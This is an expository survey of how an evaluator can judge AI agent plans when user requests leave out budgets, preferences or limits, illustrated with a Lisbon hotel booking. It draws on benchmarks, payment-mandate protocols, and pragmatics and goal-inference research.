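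The models are old now, and newer ones probably infer unstated requirements more accurately. The difference between the two kinds of requirement is still useful, because the serious gaps in a travel request are often conditional. Yang and colleagues give the example of a visa reminder, which is relevant only for international trips. Similarly, free cancellation matters mainly to people who might have to cancel.

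*LHAW* sorts gaps by experiment. A language model first splits a complete request into small pieces of information and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority of a piece is

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the Lisbon request, the dates of the conference might score 1 for criticality and 0.5 for guessability, because the agent can look them up. Their priority would be 0.5. A need for free cancellation might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, so its priority would be 1. The colour of the curtains would score 0 for criticality, so its priority would be 0.

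The model then deletes a high-priority piece, or replaces it with something vague such as "the file" or generic such as "an appropriate format". Agents attempt the altered task several times, and the researchers compare the results:

- If every attempt fails, the gap is outcome-critical.
- If some attempts succeed but the attempts end in different states, it is divergent.
- If the attempts succeed and all end in the same state, it is benign.

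Sometimes all the attempts fail in the same way because the deletion has produced a different but valid task. For example, "Find all users between 18 and 34" might become "Find all users". A language model checks for these cases so the researchers can discard them.

On 13 office tasks, deletion produced 233 candidates, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The method deliberately removes important pieces, so these figures don't mean that most gaps are serious. In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, but in *LHAW*, vague wording was worse than deletion, with 173 of 229 cases outcome-critical. The proposed explanation is that an agent may notice missing information but make a confident wrong guess about a vague phrase. The *LHAW* comparison used one model and 13 tasks, so it is still unclear which kind of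 gap does more harm.

In a further test, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the complete request and answered only questions about the removed information. The test used five models from around the start of 2026 and tasks from three benchmarks, and a task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that need many different tools, average success fell from 96% to 44% when information was removed, and rose to 73% when the agents could ask questions. On tasks in a simulated company, it fell from 66% to 30% and rose to 37%. On software repairs, tested with four of the models, it fell from 91% to 73% and rose to 79%.

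Answers to the agents' questions didn't fully make up for what the requests left out. Agents often asked poor questions, most commonly by combining several into one, and *LHAW* suggests that an early misunderstanding can also cause further failures later in the task.

The sorting predicts where questions pay off. These are the averages over the five models on MCP-Atlas:

| Kind of gap | Success without a user | Success with a user to ask |
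|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | 65% | 73% |
| Benign (20 tasks) | 94% | 94% |

The starting figure for outcome-critical gaps is low by definition, since these are the gaps that had made agents fail, but the definition doesn't explain the recovery. Nearly all the benefit of asking questions came from these gaps, and asking about benign gaps gained nothing on average.

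The MCP-Atlas results also support the reading of AM-Bench given above. When a task was missing a constraint, letting the agent ask questions raised success by 29 to 45 points, depending on the model, so answers about constraints can help a lot. But these constraints were mostly thresholds and filters that the agent needed for a correct answer, so it had more reason to notice their absence than it would with an undisclosed ban. On the other two benchmarks, the gains for constraints were mixed, and for some models success fell.

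Whether a gap is outcome-critical also depends on the agent. When they couldn't ask questions, GPT-5.2 solved none of the software repair tasks with outcome-critical gaps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. So a judge can't simply reuse a list of critical gaps compiled by testing a different agent.

The agent can't run the experiment itself either, because it can't book a hotel five times to see what happens. But a judge has an easier problem than the agent, because it has only one plan to assess and only needs to check whether filling the gap differently would change its verdict.

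By this test, most gaps stop mattering once there is a plan. Suppose that taxes and fees are always 36 euros, and the request doesn't say whether the 450-euro limit includes them. A room that costs 380 euros before taxes is within the limit either way, and one that costs 470 is over it either way. The question matters only for rooms that cost more than 414 euros and up to 450 before taxes. The room in the Lisbon plan costs 420, so the judge has to settle the question.

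## How should a judge read budgets, preferences and limits nobody stated?

The 450-euro budget in the Lisbon request leaves questions open, including whether it includes tax, though it looks like the most definite part of the request because even a simple program can compare two numbers. Preferences are harder to read, since the only evidence of them may be an old booking. Unstated limits are harder still, because the user may never have thought about them.

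### What does "under 450 euros" cover?

Whether the plan is within budget depends on the reading:

| Reading of the limit | What the judge compares with 450 euros | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stay, all charges included | 456 | 6 over |
| The whole stay, room rate only | 420 | 30 under |
| Each night, all charges included | 152 | 298 under |
| Each person, if two people share the room | 228 | 222 under |
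| The whole stay, all charges included, plus a 3% card fee for foreign purchases | About 470 | About 20 over |

Some of these readings are much more likely than others. A nightly limit is unlikely because the user gave one figure, right after "three nights". Someone willing to pay 450 euros a night would probably also want a different kind of hotel. The currency is clear here, but if a user in New York had typed only "450", the judge would have to choose between dollars and euros.

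"Under" suggests a ceiling, so the user would welcome a good room for 250 euros. A user who wrote "around 450 euros" would be giving a target and might wonder what was wrong with a room at 250.

It's also unclear whether the user would mind going over by six euros, or 1.3%, because that depends on why they set the limit. If their employer reimburses up to 450 euros, they pay the extra six euros themselves. If they have a prepaid card with 450 euros on it, the payment fails. If they picked a round number, they may not care. The judge rarely knows the reason, so it should report the overrun rather than invent a tolerance. An agent trained against a judge that let 2% pass would in effect have a limit of 459 euros.

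Without other evidence, the better default is to read the budget as covering the full bill, because wrongly assuming it covers only the room rate does more harm. That mistake leads the judge to approve a plan that overspends on a room the user can't cancel, whereas holding back a plan that was within budget only takes the user a minute to confirm it.

### How have benchmarks scored a budget?

WebShop, a simulated online shop that Yao and colleagues released in 2022, made the price limit one requirement among several. An agent read a request, searched the shop and bought a product. Its reward was

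reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price term) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The type match is 1 if the agent bought the right kind of product, and lower otherwise. Attributes are properties such as "waterproof", and options are choices such as size. The price term is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't.

In this form, the Lisbon request might have one attribute (near the conference) and one option (three nights). If the price is the full bill, the plan's reward is (1 + 1 + 0) / (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. If the user also asks for a quiet room, a desk and a double bed, that adds two attributes and one option. When the plan provides all of them, the reward rises to 5/6, or 0.83, because each added request reduces the budget's share of the score.

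The size of the overrun does not affect the reward, so a bill of 900 euros would receive the same 0.83. A room within the budget that missed two of the other five requirements would receive only 0.67. An agent trained on this reward could learn to overspend. WebShop also reported a stricter success rate, which counted only perfect rewards.

TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tested agents on planning trips of several days. It treated the user's budget as a hard constraint, so a plan that cost more than the budget failed however good the rest of it was. A soft preference, by contrast, only makes a plan better or worse. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan for only 0.6% of requests, though it had many other constraints to meet and is now a very old model.

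| Scoring rule | Bill of 420 euros | Bill of 456 euros | Bill of 900 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop's reward, two other requirements | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| WebShop's reward, five other requirements | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hard constraint, as in TravelPlanner | Pass | Fail | Fail |

When a user states a maximum budget, the hard constraint is closer to what people mean. But neither rule helps the judge decide whether taxes count toward that maximum. A benchmark's designers settle that when they choose which prices to put in its database.

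A user's limits can also clash with what is available. If every room near the venue costs at least 470 euros and the user wants to pay less, rejecting every plan won't help the user. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents plan under both kinds of limit, using 307 household tasks. If the task is to get the wrinkles out of a suit, a world constraint might be that there is no iron at home, and a user constraint might be that the user worries about very hot tools. The agent starts without knowing the constraints, proposes a plan, learns which constraints the plan broke, and tries again. None of the constraints concerns money, but a customer may similarly mention a budget only after seeing the price.

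GPT-5 did best of the ten models, with 67.75% of tasks solved. To count as solved, a task needed a final plan that broke no constraints and also got good marks from language-model raters for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Many plans met the constraints but failed on quality:

| Model | Tasks ending in a plan that broke no constraints | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
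| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |

A judge that checked only the constraints would have approved all the plans in the middle column. By the raters' standard, about a quarter of the approvals for GPT-5's plans and about 62% of those for Gemini 3.1 Pro's would have been wrong. Likewise, a hotel that costs less than 450 euros can still be a bad place to stay.

### Can the user state limits that a machine can check?

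The judge would have less to infer if users stated their limits in a form that a program could check. Google announced a system for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It is a set of rules for purchases that agents make on people's behalf. AP2's *Core Concepts* describes an "intent mandate", which the user signs in advance if they won't be there when the agent pays. An example in the documentation for AP2 version 0.1 has six fields:

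| Field | Value in the example | What it could do in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user must confirm the final basket | No | "Yes" would show the user the 456 euros before the agent paid |
| Description in ordinary language | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" | Hold the original request, including its gaps |
| Merchants | Any | Restrict the agent to certain hotels or booking sites |
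| Product codes | Any | Restrict the agent to certain rooms |
| Whether the purchase must be refundable | Yes | Rule out the plan |
| Expiry | A date and time | End the agent's permission |

Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a version of the protocol written in Rust, requires confirmation if the first field is missing. That is a sensible default because a gap in the mandate prompts the user to check.

The example mandate has no field for price. Chiao, who writes a technical blog, quotes the instructions for a sample shopping agent, which tell it to filter products by the user's price preference but never to put that preference in the mandate. The merchant sees the mandate, so this rule is presumably meant to stop sellers from raising their prices to the user's limit. For the Lisbon user, this mandate would settle the question about refunds but not the one about the budget.

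AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the user sign two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The agent completes both when it has found something to buy. The merchant then checks the purchase against the user's constraints, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code because the protocol treats every language model as a possible attacker.

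AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the constraints available in this version. For the purchase, the user can specify acceptable merchants, items and quantities. For the payment, they can specify who may receive the money, which cards or payment services the agent may use, ranges for the amount and date, and how often the agent may pay and how much in total. Another constraint ties the payment to its purchase.

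With a maximum of 450 euros, the payment of 456 euros fails because the protocol applies the limit to the final amount, including tax. The user didn't specify this, so if they meant the limit to apply to the room rate, this is a false rejection. The check also covers only the online payment. If the hotel collected 12 of the 36 euros at the front desk, the online payment would be 444 euros and would pass, though the stay would still cost 456.

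Even the format of a limit can cause mistakes. The limit for a single payment is supposed to be a whole number of cents, so 450 euros should appear as 45000. But one example in the documentation gives the maximum as 100.50. A program that followed the definition would have to reject that value or treat it as about one dollar. A longer example on the same site uses cents correctly.

No constraint in version 0.2 covers refunds or location. The user could list only refundable rooms as acceptable items, but then the agent would have to find the rooms before the user signed. Developers can add new types of constraint if they define the data format and the method of checking. That would be fairly easy for "free cancellation until 1 May". For "near the conference", someone would have to choose a maximum distance and decide whether to measure it along a walking route or in a straight line.

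The agent also has to interpret the request before it can draft either mandate, and the protocol doesn't cover how it does this. The user then approves the draft on a screen that no language model controls, but a user in a hurry may see "maximum 450 euros", assume that tax comes on top, and sign. A judge is therefore still needed, and the mandate lets it act at a better time, by comparing the draft with the request before the user signs. Ordinary code can check the booking afterwards.

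PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, in April 2026, and that Mastercard contributed its own framework, Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate their consent, and that Verifiable Intent complements it by standardising how to record and verify that consent as evidence.

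EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, is drafting a framework that would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A joint project by Visa, Mastercard and Ant International instead helps payment companies recognise trusted agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). A hotel could use it to learn whose agent is booking, but not whether the room suits the user. PYMNTS expects in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) that no single protocol will win, so a judge may have to read limits in several formats.

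### What can a judge take from the user's history?

Most preferences are never stated in a mandate, but some show up in what the user has done before. It is hard to tell which missing details the history can supply and which it can't. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this distinction. It simulates one fictional user's phone, with 26 apps and a history of 3,051 events, and gives the agent 130 tasks that leave out details.

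Each missing detail is either one the agent can infer or one it has to ask the user about. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests because those depend on the occasion. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't volunteer any information.

The study tested seven agents. These are the results for four of them:

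| Agent | Required operations carried out | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details asked about | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 26.2% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate of the seven. It carried out nearly all the operations the tasks required, such as making a reservation, but got everything right for the particular user in fewer than half of the tasks.

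Some details could be learned only by asking the user. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of these right but asked about only 15.9% of them. The two figures are averaged differently, so the gap between them is approximate, but it suggests that many of the right answers were lucky guesses. A judge that looked only at the finished booking couldn't tell a lucky guess from an answer the user had given.

The researchers found that in failed runs, agents missed details they could get only by asking the user, and they did so in two ways. In a silent guess, the agent noticed that something was missing and made up a value. One model often considered asking, then decided not to. In a silent default, the agent never noticed there was a decision to make. For example, when asked to book a round trip with no dates given, an agent kept the dates the app had already filled in.

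A judge can check where each detail in a plan came from. If a plan includes a Lisbon booking for one guest, that number might come from the request, the user's calendar or an answer to a question. If it comes from none of these, it may be the booking site's default.

A longer history helps only with details that can be inferred from it. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen 3.8-27B got 63% of those details right, compared with 35% with no history, and the full history brought no further gain. But the model asked about fewer of the details it could learn only by asking the user, 21.2% with the full history compared with 33.6% with none. A judge with years of bookings to draw on could make the same mistake and infer an answer the bookings don't support.

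Instructing Claude Sonnet 5 to clarify the task before starting raised its success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. It asked about 85.0% of the details it could learn only by asking, up from 25.7%. But only 42.5% of what it asked for was new and necessary, down from 60.4%.

Real histories are messier than this one, because the researchers changed any history with weak or mixed evidence for a preference until the evidence was clear. Even so, agents did worse when the request contradicted an old habit or when recent choices had moved away from one. For example, if a user booked window seats for years and then switched to the aisle, an agent that counts all their flights will pick a window seat.

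The study used a language model to grade the runs, and the model agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89). But the model had the user's profile and the hidden details. The result shows that a model can check a run against known preferences, which is easier than working out what the preferences are.

### When does a stored preference not apply?

Many assistants store what users tell them, such as "likes music with a strong rhythm". If the user who said this asks for something to help them sleep, the assistant should ignore that preference. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models can tell when to ignore a stored preference. They paired requests with preferences and asked whether each preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it.

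The four models' main weakness was using preferences that didn't matter. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so 86% of the time and the models between 6% and 38%, although the models' instructions reminded them to consider whether the memory applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases, and no model did so in more than 12%. But when a preference should have dominated the answer, GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time and GPT-5 82%.

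The main results from Feng and colleagues do not clearly support their argument that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 at ignoring a single irrelevant preference, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all. These models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

This error leads a judge to reject plans it should accept. If the user's memory includes "likes sea views" from a beach holiday, a judge might reject a plain room beside the conference centre. The user does like sea views, but never made them a requirement for this trip.

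When Feng and colleagues had the models consider how a user with a given preference and intention would have phrased the request, the models' accuracy improved by about 35%. Someone who wanted a sea view in Lisbon would probably have mentioned it, since most hotels near a conference don't have one. Someone who always needs a step-free room might not mention it to an assistant that has booked for them before. So whether silence counts against a stored preference depends on how likely the user would be to mention it if it applied.

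If there is no history, the agent has to find preferences through conversation. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users hidden preferences and let assistants question them before answering a request or summarising a text. They also tested the assistants on the game 20 Questions. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of things to discover. The four assistants were small models that are now out of date.

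In one example from the study, a user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant style, then dietary restrictions, and so found the preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B followed up the user's interest in Indian food with questions about regions, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about restrictions until its fifth question. The user answered every question truthfully, but the answers about regional dishes didn't reveal that the user avoids spicy food. Similarly, a long chat about Lisbon's neighbourhoods wouldn't reveal that the user is waiting for a visa.

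### Which limits go without saying?

Some limits apply even though no user would think to list them. People who ask an assistant to free up space on their phone don't add that it should keep their only copy of their wedding photos. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built their benchmark, *Implicit Intelligence*, from 205 such scenarios in four categories:

| Category | Scenarios | Example from the benchmark | Possible equivalent in Lisbon |
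|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Silencing a phone during a medical appointment may require an exception for emergency contacts | The user's flight lands a day before the conference |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Deleting old documents must not destroy files that have no backup | The payment is non-refundable and the visa is still pending |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forwarding an email thread to a vendor must not reveal internal comments on pricing | The agent sends the hotel a passport scan it doesn't need |
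| Accessibility | 33 | Setting up video calls for someone with a vision impairment should include larger text | The user has a wheelchair and the hotel has no lift |

The agent can discover these limits by inspecting its environment. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so that each of them can use one earphone to listen to a podcast. Connecting the earphones roughly satisfies the literal request, but the two people would hear different things because the phone is playing in stereo with the balance far to the right. The agent also has to check the audio settings, switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes.

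A language model simulates the phone and reports the result of each action the agent takes. The agent can't ask the user anything. Another model then checks the run against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 48.3% of scenarios. On average it met 72.7% of the criteria in a scenario, so a failed run often got much of the task right. This makes judging harder, because a plan with one serious omission can look thorough.

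The 48.3% pass rate comes from scenarios chosen partly for their difficulty, so it doesn't measure how often agents break unstated limits in everyday use. The builders made draft scenarios harder until a model failed, then kept only those on which at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%. If all the models would handle 80 out of 100 ordinary requests correctly, and the builders kept only the other 20, a 48.3% pass rate on those 20 would mean about 90% on the full 100. The same rule also removed scenarios that every model failed, so the true rate could be lower than this example suggests. All 16 models are also older than today's best.

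The reasons for failure are more useful to a judge than the pass rate. In 156 runs that met some but not all criteria, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found three recurring patterns. Agents acted without first looking for relevant information, such as a calendar conflict. They turned on a feature but not the other settings it needed. They also changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary.

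A judge can catch some of these omissions without knowing the facts. If a plan deletes old files, the judge can check whether the plan looks for backups first, even if it doesn't know which files have them. For the Lisbon trip, it can check whether the agent will look at the user's flights, visa status and access needs before paying for a nonrefundable room. A plan that includes those checks deserves more trust than one that doesn't, even if both end with the same booking.

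### What may the judge assume?

The evidence supports different defaults for budgets, preferences and unstated limits:

| | Assume by default | Assume only with evidence | Never assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | One figure for a stay is a ceiling on everything the user will have to pay | The figure excludes taxes, applies per night or per person, or can stretch by a few euros | The user would accept a higher price because the room is better |
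| Preferences | The current request takes priority over old habits | A habit from earlier trips applies to this one | A preference is relevant just because it is in memory, or the history contains details that depend on this occasion |
| Unstated limits | The user wants to avoid serious losses they can't undo, needless exposure of private information, and bookings they can't use | This user needs free cancellation or a step-free room | A value that a website filled in is the user's choice, or a limit doesn't exist because nobody mentioned it |

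## How can a goal be inferred from what a person says and does?

Most requests work even though they leave things out, because listeners are good at guessing what the speaker had in mind. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave an influential account of how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* illustrates his account with an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Alan understands that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so, because he assumes she is answering his question.

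Grice called this assumption the cooperative principle, which holds that people contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. He divided it into four maxims: be truthful (Quality), give as much information as the listener needs (Quantity), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner). If we assume the Lisbon user is following these maxims, they probably wouldn't have added "near the conference" unless distance mattered to them, and they would have said so if they would accept only the hotel next door.

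This kind of reasoning is easy to overuse. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do, and the maxim of Quantity seems to explain why, since the speaker could have said "all". But the speaker could also have said "several", and nobody takes them to deny that several athletes smoke. The same problem arises when the judge considers refunds. A user who didn't write "refundable" may not need a refundable room, may not know yet whether they need one, or may have assumed that every hotel allows cancellation. Grice's maxims fit all three explanations, so the judge also needs a way to weigh them.

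### Which goal would have produced these words?

The rational speech act model expresses Grice's idea as a calculation. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain it using a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one of these objects and may use only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose the speaker says "blue".

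A literal listener would give each blue object a probability of 0.5. A sensible speaker knows this and chooses words accordingly. To pick out the blue circle, "circle" works every time and "blue" only half the time, so the model has the speaker say "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so the speaker uses each with probability 1/2. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the word to the object:

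| Object | Probability that the speaker would say "blue" | Probability of the object after hearing "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 |

The blue square comes out ahead because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available. In general, the speaker's choice follows the rule

P(words | object) ∝ exp(α × (log P_literal(object | words) − cost of the words))

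The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The cost covers the effort of saying something longer, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. The table uses α = 1 and equal costs.

It also assumes that the listener had no prior reason to expect one object over another. A strong expectation can outweigh the choice of words. If the listener had started with a probability of 0.7 for the blue circle and 0.3 for the blue square, the circle would still be more likely after "blue", at about 0.61.

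A judge can treat a request in the same way, with goals in place of objects. It asks which goal would have made the user choose these words, and it can add what the user did:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal) × P(actions | goal)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of the goal before the judge sees the evidence. The other two are likelihoods. The judge multiplies the three terms for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

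Suppose the Lisbon user has one of two goals. "Close" means that they mainly want a short walk to the venue, and "cheap" means that they mainly want to save money. The numbers are invented:

| Goal | Prior | Probability of writing "near the conference" | Product | Posterior | Probability that the plan is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cheap | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

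The probability that the plan is acceptable is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Without the words "near the conference" it would have been 0.60. Whether 0.78 is enough to approve the plan depends on how serious a mistake would be.

The two likelihoods add up to 1 here, but they don't have to. Only their ratio affects the posterior, so 0.4 and 0.1 would give the same answer.

Suppose the user also sorted the hotels by price before handing the task to the agent, and that people do this with probability 0.3 if they want "close" and 0.6 if they want "cheap". The products become 0.12 and 0.06, the posterior for "close" falls to 0.67, and the plan is acceptable with probability 0.70.

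Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if words and actions are independent once the goal is fixed. If the user ticked a filter labelled "near the conference" and then copied the label into the request, the tick and the words are one piece of evidence. A judge that counted both, each at 0.8 to 0.2, would give "close" a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.8.

### Planning in reverse

A program can find the probability of someone's actions given a goal by working out what a sensible person with that goal would do. Researchers call this method of inferring goals inverse planning, because ordinary planning starts with a goal and produces actions.

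People don't always take the best route, so the models usually make an action less likely the more it adds to the total cost:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal after that action)

If going left reaches the goal in five steps and going right reaches it in seven, a person with β = 1 goes left with probability 0.88. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, so their actions give no evidence of their goal.

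*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) combines inverse planning with language. In its simple game, a human and a robot move around a grid to fetch one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors that need keys of the right colour. The human might say "Can you pass me the blue key?" An outside observer has to work out which gem the pair is after.

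The study compared the model's inferences with those of 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The correlation between the two sets of inferences was 0.96. Instructions made the inferences faster and more certain, and the players' movements clarified much of what the instructions left unclear.

The observer in this study treats the robot's moves as evidence about the goal, because the model assumes that human and robot share a plan. A judge can't assume that the user and agent share one. If it took the agent's choice of a non-refundable room as a sign that the user wanted one, it would approve almost any plan. InferAct, an existing judge, also infers a task from the agent's behaviour, but it checks the agent by comparing that task with the user's request.

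### How CLIPS follows an ambiguous instruction

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, moved from the observer's position to the assistant's. Their system, CLIPS, has to infer what the human wants and then help. It works in five steps:

1. It lists the possible goals and gives each the same prior.
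2. For each goal, it computes a joint plan, covering what the human would do and what the human would expect the assistant to do.
3. It picks out the important actions in each plan, such as unlocking a door, and forms possible commands from small groups of them. A language model then estimates how likely a person giving each command would be to use the words that the human actually used.
4. It updates the probability of each goal using the human's words and actions. It leaves out its own actions, which it chose without knowing the goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far might conclude that the human didn't need any help.
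5. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals according to their probabilities.

In one problem, the human asks for a red key when there are three red keys. CLIPS picks the one the human would need on the way to the most likely gem. In another, the human asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. When the human asks it to open a red door and there are two red doors, it opens the one that leads to both likely gems.

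Booking a room in Lisbon can be similar to the last case. If the agent doesn't know whether the user might cancel, a refundable room at a similar price suits both users who might and users who won't. A judge could run the same calculation on the plan and an alternative, but it would have to know that the alternative exists.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem game and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the tasks included laying a table and preparing ingredients. For example, if the human has put out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant should bring three forks and three knives. They compared CLIPS with methods that used only the words, only the actions, or the instruction's literal meaning without accounting for the goal. In the gem game, they also compared it with GPT-4V, an early model that could read images.

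| Method | Gems: probability given to the true goal | Gems: chosen help that was correct | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: chosen help that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal (better of two versions in the gem game) | – | 65% | – | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |
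| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |

Guessing at random among the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone were weak evidence of the goal. Adding them to the words still raised the true goal's probability from 0.55 to 0.74.

The human figures come from 100 people who each judged 15 of the gem problems. Their average ratings correlated with CLIPS's at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for how to help. Nobody could have reached 1.00 on the true goal, because in some problems the evidence fits several gems equally well. CLIPS often helped correctly even in those problems, since the same key may be useful for several goals.

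These are small worlds with known rules, and the researchers wrote the problems themselves. GPT-4V is also long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The useful result for a judge is the comparison between the versions of CLIPS, which shows how much worse the method does when it ignores either the words or the actions.

CLIPS needs a formal description of its world to compute plans, and nobody has one for hotel bookings. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model for this step too, in a building task where the human and robot see the target from different sides. The model predicts what the human would do under each possible goal, then scores how well each prediction fits what the human did. A judge could do the same for a booking, but its probabilities would then depend on how well the language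 model predicts people.

### A stated limit as evidence

Even an explicit instruction may not be exactly what the person giving it wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She writes the reward with only lawns and dirt paths in mind, so it doesn't mention lava. A robot that follows it literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

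Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the one Alice really wants. It assumes that she would probably write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the setting she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward, setting) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in that setting)

Here β sets how good Alice is at writing rewards. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour on a map with no lava. So the reward she wrote for such a map gives the robot no evidence about whether she minds lava, and the robot should be unsure.

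The same reasoning applies to "under 450 euros". The user might mean "spend less than 450 euros" or "spend less than 450 euros on a room I can cancel". If they pictured a city where every hotel allows cancellation, both rules would lead to the same booking, so they would have no reason to say "refundable" and the judge can't infer anything from its absence. If they had just been looking at a page that offered both refundable and non-refundable rates, the omission would be better evidence that they don't mind which they get. So before a judge infers anything from an omission, it should consider what the user had probably seen or thought about.

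Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. The robot sampled several possible true rewards and chose a route that did well even under the worst of them. In the simpler versions, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often didn't. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the other did worse because it had to reason from routes planned on the classifier's labels, which have no simple linear relation to the raw readings.

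This caution also rules out good options. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will avoid even a pot of gold, and a judge that planned for the worst possible user would reject a good serviced apartment because the request said "hotel". The researchers expected the robot would need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

### Can language models recover a hidden goal?

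Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can make this kind of inference without a special program around them. In their motivating example, a user asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the user's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

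The test used 500 formal planning problems, 100 in each of five domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing planetary rovers. Each goal was a set of two to six facts that should be true at the end, such as "block 3 is on block 4". The researchers removed one to five of these facts from the robot's copy of the problem. They also gave the imaginary user some false beliefs about the starting situation, so the plan the user expected wouldn't work.

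The language model received the user's expected plan, the rules of the domain, both descriptions of the starting situation, and the goals that the robot already had. It had to name the full set of goals. An answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and no others.

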